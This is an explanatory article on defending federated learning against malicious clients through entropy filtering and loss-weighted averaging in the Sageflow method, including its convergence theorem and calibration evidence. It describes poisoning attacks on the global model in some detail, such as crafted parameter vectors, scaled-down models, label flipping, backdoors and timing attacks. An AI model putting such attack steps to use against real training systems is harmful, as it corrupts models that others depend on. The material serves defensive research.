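# Entropy-based filtering of client models in federated learning

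## What is being filtered, and what does prediction entropy measure?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a shared global model. A malicious client can send a model designed to spoil the global model. Entropy-based filtering defends against such clients. The server runs every model it receives on a small dataset of its own, measures how uncertain the predictions are, and discards any model whose uncertainty exceeds a set limit.

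### One round of training

The name and the standard method come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long vector of parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ then makes one or more passes over its $n_k$ local examples with stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting the parameters a little after each small batch so as to reduce the error. It ends up with a parameter vector of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns that to the server. The server takes a weighted average:

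$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

This rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. A client with 600 examples counts for twice as much as a client with 300. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a useful model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the classifiers had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg meets this condition because all clients in a round start from the same parameters.

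The number of clients varies widely. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives typical figures for a system of phones as 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, with each device likely to take part only once. A federation of organisations typically has 2 to 100 members, most of which join every round. A single malicious client may be insignificant among thousands of phones, but among ten hospitals it is a tenth of the clients and can attack in every round.

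### What the server cannot see

The training data never leave the clients because they may be private, such as medical records or everything a person types on a phone. The server therefore cannot check what data a model learned from. AEPD and EDPS (2025), the Spanish and European Union data protection authorities, note that the server cannot compare data sources and may struggle to judge whether any of them is credible. The server also has to trust the count $n_k$ that each client reports, which sets that client's weight in the average.

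If all clients held similar data, the server could at least look for the odd one out. Usually they do not. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes from the same distribution, and client datasets are typically non-IID: one user's photographs or messages are not a fair sample of everybody's. Clients can differ in several ways:

- Some hold classes that others lack. Kangaroos, in the survey's example, turn up only in Australia or in zoos.
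- The same class can look different from one client to the next, as the same word does in two people's handwriting.
- Two clients can attach different labels to the same input, for instance when they judge the sentiment of a sentence.
- Some clients simply have far more data.

Experiments mostly create the missing-classes kind because it is easy to make from an existing dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave two to each of 100 clients. Most clients therefore had only two of the ten digits, a split they called "pathological". FedAvg still worked on it, but slowly. With one choice of settings, a small convolutional network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when the images were evenly shuffled and in 229 rounds on the pathological split.

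Honest clients, often called "benign" in papers, send back quite different models when their data differ. An honest client that has seen only threes and eights moves the parameters in a different direction from one that has seen only ones and sevens. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason why malicious models are hard to detect. The paper also lists the server's lack of raw data to check against and the fact that FedAvg weights models only by data volume.

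### What one bad model can do to an average

An average has no built-in resistance to an extreme value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for distributed training in general: if the server combines the vectors it receives by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious participant can make the result equal any vector it likes. The proof is one line of algebra. Suppose malicious client $b$ wants the FedAvg result to be $U$. It sends

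$$w^b = \frac{n}{n_b}\,U - \sum_{k \neq b} \frac{n_k}{n_b}\, w^k$$

and when the server averages, the second term cancels every other client's contribution. Take ten clients with equal amounts of data and a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 1. The attacker wants the average to be −5, so it sends −59, and (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else is sending, and a −59 among ones would be easy to notice. *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), which introduced entropy-based filtering, used a less conspicuous attack in which each malicious client sends −0.1 times its true model, a vector much smaller than an honest one. If a fifth of the participants do this, and the honest models all lie close to some $w$, the average is about 0.8$w$ − 0.02$w$ = 0.78$w$. Every parameter shrinks by roughly a fifth in every round, and honest training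 has to reverse the shrinkage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this attack reduced FedAvg's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

The server can replace the average with a rule that ignores outlying vectors, such as Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, which picks the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. Krum's guarantee requires the honest vectors to be independent draws from one distribution. Non-IID data violates that condition, and a distance-based rule can then misclassify an unusual client as malicious. The alternative is to judge a model by how it behaves rather than by where its parameters lie. The server cannot see the client's data, but under plain FedAvg it receives the client's complete model and can run that model on whatever inputs the server has.

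### Three kinds of attack

In **model poisoning**, the malicious client alters the parameters before sending them. It can send any values, including ones that no training process would produce. The shrunken, sign-reversed model above is an example.

In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client then trains on it normally. The simplest form is label flipping, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as generating training examples with incorrect or altered labels. For example, an attacker might relabel every 3 as a 4.

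A **backdoor attack** makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. In an example from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, adding a small visual mark to a picture of a green car makes the model classify it as a bird. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data, altering the parameters, or both.

The survey treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since corrupt data alter the parameters sent to the server. The distinction still matters for a filter that measures confidence, because a model trained on flipped labels has whatever confidence ordinary training produces, while a model whose parameters were altered directly may have lost it.

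### Softmax and entropy

A neural network that sorts inputs into $Q$ classes ends by computing one score $z_q$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_q = \frac{e^{z_q}}{\sum_{r=1}^{Q} e^{z_r}}$$

All the $P_q$ are positive, add up to 1, and depend only on the gaps between scores. With ten classes, if one class scores 6.8 higher than the other nine, which all have equal scores, its probability is 0.99. If all the network's scores were ten times smaller, the gap would be 0.68, and the same class would have a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for each of the others. It would still be the predicted class, so accuracy would not change, but the prediction would be much less confident.

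Shannon entropy condenses the whole list of probabilities into one measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{Q} P_q \ln P_q$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A term with $P_q = 0$ counts as zero. Entropy is at its lowest, 0, when one class has all the probability, and at its highest, $\ln Q$, when all classes have the same. Three predictions over ten classes give an idea of the scale:

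- A uniform prediction, 0.1 on every class, has entropy −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10 = 2.303 nats.
- An even split between two classes, with nothing on the other eight, has entropy ln 2 = 0.693.
- With 0.99 on one class and the remaining 0.01 shared equally by the other nine, the favoured class contributes 0.010 and the other nine together 0.068, for a total of about 0.08.

These figures are for a single input. A model's prediction entropy is the average of $H$ over a set of inputs. The filter computes this average over the server's own small dataset, the public data.

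### Confident and right are different things

The formula for $H$ uses only the predicted probabilities, not the true class, so the server can compute entropy on unlabelled images. Reordering the $P_q$ leaves the sum unchanged, so entropy does not depend on which class has the high probability. If one model assigns 0.99 to "shoe" for a picture of a shoe and another assigns 0.99 to "shirt", both predictions have an entropy of 0.08.

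Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that classifiers usually minimise in training, does depend on the answer. For an input whose true class is $y$ it is

$$L = -\ln P_y$$

so it looks only at the probability on the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The three predictions above compare as follows, in nats:

| Prediction over ten classes | Entropy | Loss if a favoured class is correct | Loss if another class is correct |
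|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every class | 2.303 | 2.303 (no class is favoured) | 2.303 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.693 | 0.693 | unlimited |
| 0.99 on one class, the rest shared equally | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.80 |

The model that classifies the shoe as a shirt has a loss of 6.80, about three times that of a model that assigns every class the same probability. Entropy is the average loss a model would have if the true classes occurred with exactly the probabilities it assigns to them. It uses the model's own probabilities in place of labels, so it can be computed without labels but cannot show whether a prediction is wrong.

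The server could label its data and filter on loss instead, but loss can make an honest client look malicious when clients' data are non-IID. In an extreme case, an honest client has seen only two of the ten classes, and its model now assigns every image to one of those two with probability 0.99. On a public dataset with equal numbers of each class, and supposing the model gets its own two classes right, its average loss is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 6.80, or about 5.4. A model so damaged that it gives every class probability 0.1 has a loss of only 2.3. A filter that prefers low loss would therefore favor the damaged model, while one that prefers low entropy would favor the honest model, whose entropy is 0.08 compared with 2.3. Forgetting is less complete in practice because real clients start each round from the global model, but Park and colleagues found a model poisoning attack in which entropy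 identified the malicious clients and loss did not.

A model can have low prediction entropy and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that assigns probability 0.99 to "shirt" for every image in a balanced ten-class dataset has an entropy of 0.08 but is right a tenth of the time.

### The idea of the filter

Park and colleagues' filter is based on the expectation that a model a client has trained honestly will make confident predictions, even if the client had only a few classes to learn from, because minimising cross-entropy pushes the probability of each training label towards 1. Some ways of tampering with the parameters make a model's predictions close to uniform. Before averaging the clients' models, the server therefore runs each one on the public data and discards it if the average entropy of its predictions is above a fixed threshold. The remaining models go into the new global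 model.

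## How does Sageflow decide which client models to keep?

Sageflow first filters client models with an entropy threshold, then weights each remaining model by its loss on the public data, giving less weight to models with higher loss. It applies both steps within a scheme for handling models that arrive late.

Sageflow began as Jungwuk Park's master's thesis under Jaekyun Moon at KAIST in South Korea. Park called the method Sself, for "semi-synchronous entropy and loss based filtering/averaging", in *Robust federated learning against stragglers and adversaries* (2021). The name Sageflow comes from "staleness-aware grouping with entropy-based filtering and loss-weighted averaging". Park, Dong-Jun Han, Minseok Choi and Moon used it in a July 2021 workshop paper, *Handling Both Stragglers and Adversaries for Robust Federated Learning*, which already had the final algorithm and theorem. They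 published the full version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### Slow clients and attackers together

Park and colleagues wanted one method to handle both slow clients ("stragglers") and malicious ones, because common remedies for slowness can make attacks worse. If the server waits for every client, each round takes as long as the slowest one needs. If it sets a deadline and ignores late models, it loses data and may also raise the attack ratio.

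Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several well-placed models instead of picking one, tolerates $f$ malicious clients among $N$ if $2f + 2 < N$. It can therefore tolerate three attackers among ten models, but only one among five. If two of ten clients are malicious, and both their models are among only five that arrive before the deadline, the guarantee no longer holds.

A server can also stop waiting altogether. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, proposed FedAsync, in which the server updates the global model whenever a single client model $w_{\text{new}}$ comes in:

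$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\, w_{\text{new}}$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be smaller when the client started from an older global model. Slow clients then don't delay the others. But Krum and similar defences compare client models with one another, and a FedAsync server has only one model at a time. Loss weighting also needs several models, since a weight is only meaningful relative to other weights. The entropy threshold would still work, because the server can apply it to a single model.

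Sageflow's server works to a deadline but keeps late models for a later round. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Sageflow among the fully asynchronous methods, which update each time a model arrives. This does not match the published algorithm, in which the server collects a batch of models before each update.

### Grouping by starting round

In round $t$ the server sends the global model $w_t$, stamped with the round number, to a random set of clients. It waits for a fixed time and then processes every model that has arrived since the last deadline, including models that clients began training in earlier rounds. If the server can identify clients that are still busy with an older model, it can pick others. Otherwise, a busy client ignores the new request.

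The server groups arriving models by the round they started from. Let $U_t^{(i)}$ be the set of clients whose models started from $w_i$ and arrived in round $t$, and let $w_i(k)$ be the model that client $k$ trained from $w_i$. The group's staleness is $t - i + 1$, so a model that arrives on time has staleness 1 and a model that is one round late has staleness 2.

All models in a group started from the same global model, the condition under which McMahan and colleagues found that averaging works. Grouping also makes comparing losses fairer. An honest client that responds late started from an older and less accurate global model, so the model it returns will probably have a higher loss, and the server should not treat that as a sign of bad data.

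### The entropy threshold

With $n_{\text{pub}}$ inputs in the public data, the prediction entropy of client $k$'s model is

$$E(k) = \frac{1}{n_{\text{pub}}} \sum_{j=1}^{n_{\text{pub}}} H(x_j; k)$$

where $H(x_j; k)$ is the entropy of its prediction on input $x_j$. The server keeps only the clients below the threshold:

$$\tilde U_t^{(i)} = \{\, k \in U_t^{(i)} : E(k) < E_{\text{th}} \,\}$$

A model exactly at the threshold goes too.

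The threshold is an absolute number, so each model passes or fails regardless of what other clients have sent. Sageflow's server may therefore remove no models or nine out of ten, whereas Multi-Krum removes a number that the operator sets in advance. Sageflow doesn't need an estimate of how many clients are malicious or a majority of honest clients. However, the filtering depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Park and colleagues mostly used 1 nat, and 2 nats against backdoor attacks, on ten-class datasets where the maximum entropy is 2.303 nats.

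### Weighting the survivors by loss

The survivors do not count equally. For each one the server computes the average cross-entropy loss on the public data, $F_{\text{pub}}$, and gives the client the weight

$$\beta_i^{(k)}(\delta) = \frac{n_k \,/\, F_{\text{pub}}(w_i(k))^{\delta}}{\sum_{j \in \tilde U_t^{(i)}} n_j \,/\, F_{\text{pub}}(w_i(j))^{\delta}}$$

where $n_k$ is again the number of examples that client $k$ reports. The weights in a group add up to 1. The group's combined model is then

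$$v_{t+1}^{(i)} = \sum_{k \in \tilde U_t^{(i)}} \beta_i^{(k)}(\delta)\; w_i(k)$$

The exponent $\delta$ controls how much a high loss reduces a model's weight. With $\delta = 0$, the loss has no effect and the rule is FedAvg. With $\delta = 1$, a model with twice the loss gets half the weight, and with $\delta = 2$ it gets a quarter. As $\delta$ grows further, nearly all the weight goes to the model with the lowest loss.

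Unlike the entropy threshold, this step needs labels on the public data. It adds little computation because one pass of the public data through a model gives the probabilities used to calculate both entropy and loss. The total computation per round grows in proportion to the number of public examples, the number of client models and the size of each model.

### Combining the groups

The server now has one model per starting round. It gives each group a share that grows with the group's data and falls with its staleness:

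$$\alpha_t^{(i)}(\lambda) \;\propto\; \frac{\sum_{k \in U_t^{(i)}} n_k}{(t - i + 1)^{\lambda}}$$

The shares add up to 1. When the staleness exponent $\lambda$ is 0.5, a group that is one round late counts 0.71 times as much per training example as a group that is on time, and a group that is two rounds late counts 0.58 times as much. When $\lambda$ is 1.5, the factors are 0.35 and 0.19. Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for handwritten digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and to 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

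Finally the server mixes the result with the old global model:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\, w_t + \gamma \sum_{i=0}^{t} \alpha_t^{(i)}(\lambda)\; v_{t+1}^{(i)}$$

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the global model change more slowly. Park and colleagues set it to 0.5 at the start of runs with slow clients but no attackers. In runs with attackers but no slow clients, they set it to 1, which gives the old model no weight.

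Both the mixing and the discount have precedents in FedAsync. Xie and colleagues tried several discounts, including the same power of staleness, but they applied the discount to the mixing weight, so a stale model moved the global model less. Sageflow's discount only divides a fixed total, $\gamma$, among the groups. If only one group arrives in a round, it gets all of $\gamma$ however stale it is.

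Sageflow gives late models less weight, whereas *FedStaleWeight* (2024) gives stale updates extra weight to make training fairer between fast and slow clients. A malicious client can also be late on purpose, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes including honest slow clients while keeping out malicious ones as a key design challenge. Sageflow's server applies the same entropy threshold to late and punctual models and does not use lateness to judge a client's honesty.

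### A round with five clients

Five punctual clients with equal amounts of data return models in the same round. The threshold is 1 nat and $\delta = 1$.

| Client | Entropy | Loss | 1 / loss | Weight in Sageflow | Weight without the entropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 31.5% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.800 | 25.2% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.250 | 39.4% | 34.6% |
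| 4 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.125 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.435 | discarded | 12.0% |

Client 5's model gives every class nearly the same probability, so the server discards it. The inverse losses of the other four add up to 3.175, and each client's weight is its inverse loss divided by that total. Under FedAvg, each of the five clients would have had a weight of 20%.

With loss weighting alone, client 5 would have kept 12% of the average, more than three times the weight of client 4, because its loss of 2.30 is only about two to three times that of clients 1, 2 and 3. With the entropy filter alone, client 4 would have had a quarter of the average, because its model is the most confident of the five, although it is also the most often wrong. Loss weighting cuts client 4's share to 3.9%.

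Client 4 may be malicious, for example because it trained on flipped labels, or it may be honest and hold only a few classes. The server has the same two numbers in either case, so it assigns the same weight. Sageflow therefore limits the influence of both data poisoners and honest clients with unusual data, and a higher $\delta$ limits both further. With $\delta = 5$, which Park and colleagues used against backdoor attacks, client 4's weight falls below 0.001%. Client 3's weight rises to 70%, while client 2's drops to 7% even though its loss of 1.25 is unremarkable.

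The weights also depend on how much data each client reports. If client 4 claimed eight times as much data as it has, the claim would exactly offset its loss of 8.0 and raise its weight to 25%. In Park and colleagues' experiments, every client had the same amount of data, so the attackers never inflated their counts.

### A poisoned model in a small group

The server compares losses only within a group, so loss weighting is weaker when a group is small. Suppose the example also has two late clients, which are one round behind and each have as much data as each of the other five. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the punctual group's share is proportional to 5 and the late group's to $2/\sqrt{2} = 1.41$. After mixing with the old global model, the punctual group makes up 39% of the new global model and the late group 11%.

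Now suppose one of the late models fails the entropy test, and the other passes but has a loss of 8.0, the same as client 4's. The passing model is the only one left in its group, so it gets all of the group's weight regardless of its loss and makes up 11% of the new global model. Client 4's model makes up 1.5%, about a seventh as much, because it shares its group's weight with other models.

Part of the difference arises because the formula for the group shares sums over $U_t^{(i)}$, the clients in the group before filtering. The models that pass the test therefore also receive the share of the models in their group that the server discarded. If the server counted only the data behind the models that passed, the late model would make up 7.5% instead of 11%. If every model in a group fails the test, the formulas still give the group a share but there is no model to apply it to, so an implementer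 has to decide where that share goes.

An attacker could exploit small groups by delaying its model until few others from the same starting round are still to arrive. Park and colleagues drew each client's delay at random, so their experiments do not cover attackers that choose when to send.

### The convergence theorem

Park and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the global model can end up from the best possible one. Let $F(w)$ be the loss over all clients' data and $w^*$ the parameters that minimise it. Each honest client takes $J$ steps of gradient descent per round with learning rate $\eta$. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

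- $F$ is $\mu$-strongly convex. Its graph is a single bowl that curves upward at a rate of at least $\mu$ everywhere.
- $F$ is $L$-smooth, meaning that its slope does not change faster than a rate $L$, and $\eta < 1/L$.
- At every step, the gradient that an honest client computes on its own data differs from the gradient of $F$ by at most $\rho_1$ in expected squared distance.

After $T$ rounds the expected excess loss then satisfies

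$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T) - F(w^*)] \;\le\; \nu^T\,[F(w_0) - F(w^*)] + (1-\nu^T)\, Z$$

with

$$\nu = 1 - \gamma + \gamma(1-\eta\mu)^J, \qquad Z = \frac{\rho_1 + 2\mu\, G_{\max}(\lambda) + 2\mu\, \Omega_{\max}(E_{\text{th}}, \delta)}{2\eta\mu^2}$$

Since $\nu$ is below 1, the influence of the starting point shrinks toward zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\mu = 1$ and $J = 5$, it halves about every 14 rounds if $\gamma = 1$ and about every 28 if $\gamma = 0.5$. The error $Z$ remains, with one term for the disagreement between clients' gradients, one for stale models and one for attackers.

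The stale-model term $G_{\max}$ is the largest value, over all rounds, of the average amount by which the older global models' losses exceed the current one's, with each starting round weighted by its share $\alpha$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces it by shifting weight to recent groups. The attacker term $\Omega_{\max}$ is the largest value, over all rounds and groups, of

$$\Omega_t^{(i)}(E_{\text{th}}, \delta) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{malicious survivors}} \beta_i^{(k)}(\delta)\,\bigl[F(w_i(k)) - F(w^*)\bigr]$$

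This is the excess loss of each malicious model that passed the entropy test, multiplied by the weight it received.

The proof tracks the loss through one round. Strong convexity and smoothness ensure that each honest gradient step multiplies the expected excess loss by at most $1-\eta\mu$ and adds at most $\eta\rho_1/2$. When the server averages the models, convexity guarantees that the loss of the averaged model is no higher than the average of their losses. That average splits into an honest part, which shrinks from round to round, and a malicious part. The proof does not bound the malicious part, but defines it as $\Omega$ and keeps it in the final result.

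The theorem therefore shows only that the global model ends up near the optimum if the malicious models that pass the filter have little weight or little excess loss, and the other error terms are small. It does not show that the filter removes malicious models. The proof would still hold if the server chose which models to keep by coin toss instead of by entropy, with $\Omega$ standing for the damage done by the malicious models it kept. No assumption links the public data to the clients' data, or low entropy to honesty.

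Park and colleagues argued from their measurements that $\Omega$ is small. They had observed a wide gap in entropy between honest clients and attackers in one model poisoning attack, and higher losses for attackers under data poisoning and scaled backdoor attacks. They showed that if a malicious model's loss is well above that of some honest model in its group, the malicious model's contribution to $\Omega$ tends to zero as $\delta$ grows. This follows from the formula for the weights, but the premise about losses rests on observations of particular attacks.

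Suppose client 4 in the five-client round is malicious, the public loss is a fair estimate of $F$, and the lowest possible loss is close to zero. Client 4 then contributes 0.039 × 8.0, or about 0.31, to $\Omega$, compared with 2.0 if the four survivors had equal weights. The bound divides $\Omega$ by $\eta\mu$, so with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\mu = 1$, client 4 alone adds about 31 to the permitted excess loss. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so the bound rules out very little.

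The theorem assumes that the loss function is strongly convex, but the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameter vector but not the function the network computes, so a good solution normally has many equally good copies, whereas a strongly convex function has exactly one minimum. McMahan and colleagues noted that, without convexity, averaging parameters "could produce an arbitrarily bad model". The step of the proof that bounds the loss of an average also fails without convexity. The theorem therefore does not apply to any of the models in Sageflow's experiments, which were all convolutional networks. Xie and colleagues had proved that FedAsync converges for a restricted family of non-convex functions, but only without attackers.

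The assumption about gradients is hard to reconcile with non-IID data. A client with data from only two classes computes gradients that favour those classes. Because $\rho_1$ must be large enough to cover the most unusual honest client at every step, the bound is loosest for non-IID data, which Sageflow was meant to handle.

It also includes no penalty for discarding honest clients. If no malicious model passes the test, $\Omega$ is zero, and $Z$ is the same whether twenty honest models survive or one. But a global model built from one client with two classes would learn little about the other eight. In experiments, Park and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.3 gave poor accuracy because the server discarded too many clients. The bound also doesn't reflect a drawback of raising $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ improves the bound by reducing $G_{\max}$, but at very high values the server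 in effect ignores late models, and the global model misses what it could have learned from their data.

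## Are honest clients' models really confident?

Honest clients' models were confident in Park and colleagues' main tests of Sageflow, because ordinary training pushes a network's predictions towards certainty and each client had data from only two classes. But when clients hold more varied data, or the public data differ from their own, honest models can be so uncertain that an entropy threshold of 1 nat rejects most of them.

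### Why training raises confidence

The cross-entropy loss on one example changes with the score $z_q$ of class $q$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_q} = \begin{cases} P_q - 1 & \text{if } q \text{ is the correct class} \\ P_q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent raises the correct class's score as long as that class has a probability below 1, and lowers every other score as long as its class has a probability above 0. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the updates get smaller but never stop, even on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

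The effect on entropy is large. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct one leads the other nine, which are level, by a given gap:

| Gap in score | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The prediction is correct in every row; only the confidence changes.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that large networks are so confident because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) treats the network's class scores as a vector. The vector's direction determines the predicted class, and lengthening the vector always lowers the loss on a correctly classified example.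 *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) reports that experiments confirmed that the average size of the scores tends to grow during training.

Misclassified examples counteract this, because a longer vector increases their loss. A client with little data may soon have few such examples left. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, each client had 490 images from two classes and went through them five times per round in batches of ten, for a total of 245 gradient steps.

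### Confidence and overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with probability 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by the probability of the predicted class, measures the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

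Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth, greater width and batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network) were all associated with worse calibration, while stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) was associated with better calibration. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network's classifications became more accurate as its probabilities got worse.

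Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, cite this overconfidence as the reason why honest clients have low entropy. But overconfidence is a gap between confidence and accuracy, while the filter responds to confidence alone. Measurements by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show how far apart the two can be. They trained ordinary networks centrally, on whole datasets, and recorded the average probability of the predicted class on test images:

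| Dataset | Accuracy | Average top probability | Possible average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 0.991 | 0.01–0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 0.949 | 0.05–0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 0.751 | 0.29–1.71 |

Hein and colleagues did not report entropy, but the top probability $p$ bounds it from below and above. A prediction's entropy is at least $-\ln p$, and it is highest when the other classes share the remaining $1-p$ equally. Both bounds also hold between average entropy and average $p$, because the lower bound is convex in $p$ and the upper bound is concave.

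The MNIST network's entropy was close to zero even though it was not overconfident, because handwritten digits are easy to classify and it was nearly always right. The CIFAR-100 network was the most overconfident of the three, by seven percentage points, but the least confident. An honest model can therefore pass the filter because its task is easy, and overconfidence does not guarantee that a model on a hard task will pass.

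More recent networks can also be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer image networks on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and found this in all three. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, so its average top probability was about 0.77. With a thousand classes, that allows an average entropy of up to 2.1 nats. The study did not cover federated learning, but a client that starts from such a network could send an accurate model that fails a threshold of 1.

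Federated training seems to increase overconfidence, which helps the filter. Chu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100 centrally and with FedAvg across 50 non-IID clients. The calibration error was 5.80% with central training and 10.52% with FedAvg, and the federated models were overconfident. These figures are for the global model, though, whereas the filter tests clients' models before averaging.

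### Confident about classes a client does not have

Park and colleagues argued that a client with few classes still makes confident predictions on the classes it holds. In their main tests, each client held two of ten classes and the public data were a random 2% of the whole training set, so this argument applies to only about 20% of the public images. The rest belonged to classes the client did not have.

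Suppose an honest model has an entropy of 0.08 nats on images from its own two classes and is completely unsure about the other eight, with an entropy of 2.303 nats. Its average entropy is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 2.303 = 1.86 nats, so a filter with a threshold of 1 rejects it. To pass, the model must be confident about most images from classes it did not train on. If it chooses only between its own two classes, it passes, but its confident predictions are wrong for four-fifths of the public data.

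This happens because, for a class that a client lacks, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is $P_q$ on every training example. $P_q$ is always positive, so every training step pushes the score down. Part of the score is usually a constant that the network adds for every input. As that constant falls, the class loses probability even on images that belong to it.

Once a model spreads its probability over two classes alone, its entropy cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.693, the value for an even split. Every such model passes a threshold of 1, including one that cannot tell its two classes apart. Some probability may remain on the other eight classes. If that share is $\varepsilon$, the entropy is at most

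$$-\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\ln 2 + \varepsilon \ln 8$$

which reaches 1 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.06. An honest two-class client is therefore safe as long as its model leaves less than about 6% of the probability, on average, to classes it does not have.

Park and colleagues' plots agree with this. In a Fashion-MNIST run with label flipping as the attack, the entropy axis ends at 0.5 nats.

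The ceiling rises with the number of classes a client holds. It is ln 3 = 1.10 for three classes, 1.61 for five, and 2.30 for all ten. It is below the threshold only for clients with one or two classes. Three classes per client is still a severe split, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) uses it as an example of highly non-IID data. A client with three or more classes may still be confident, but the ceiling no longer guarantees that it passes. The main tests therefore used honest clients that were unusually easy for the filter to accept.

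### Public data unlike the client's own

Public data may also come from a different source than the clients' data. Hein and colleagues proved that many networks can be extremely confident about inputs unlike anything they trained on. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region the same units are active, and the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

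$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

As a factor $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. Within that region, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, and it works for almost every starting direction. Hein and colleagues also showed that networks built from radial basis functions become almost uniform far from their training data, so confidence on unusual inputs depends on the type of network and does not follow from honest training in general.

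The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Networks can still be highly confident within that limit. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the resulting images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

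On ordinary images from other datasets, the same networks were less sure:

| Trained on | Shown | Average top probability | Possible average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.22–0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.28–1.09 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.42–1.41 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 0.492 | 0.71–1.81 |

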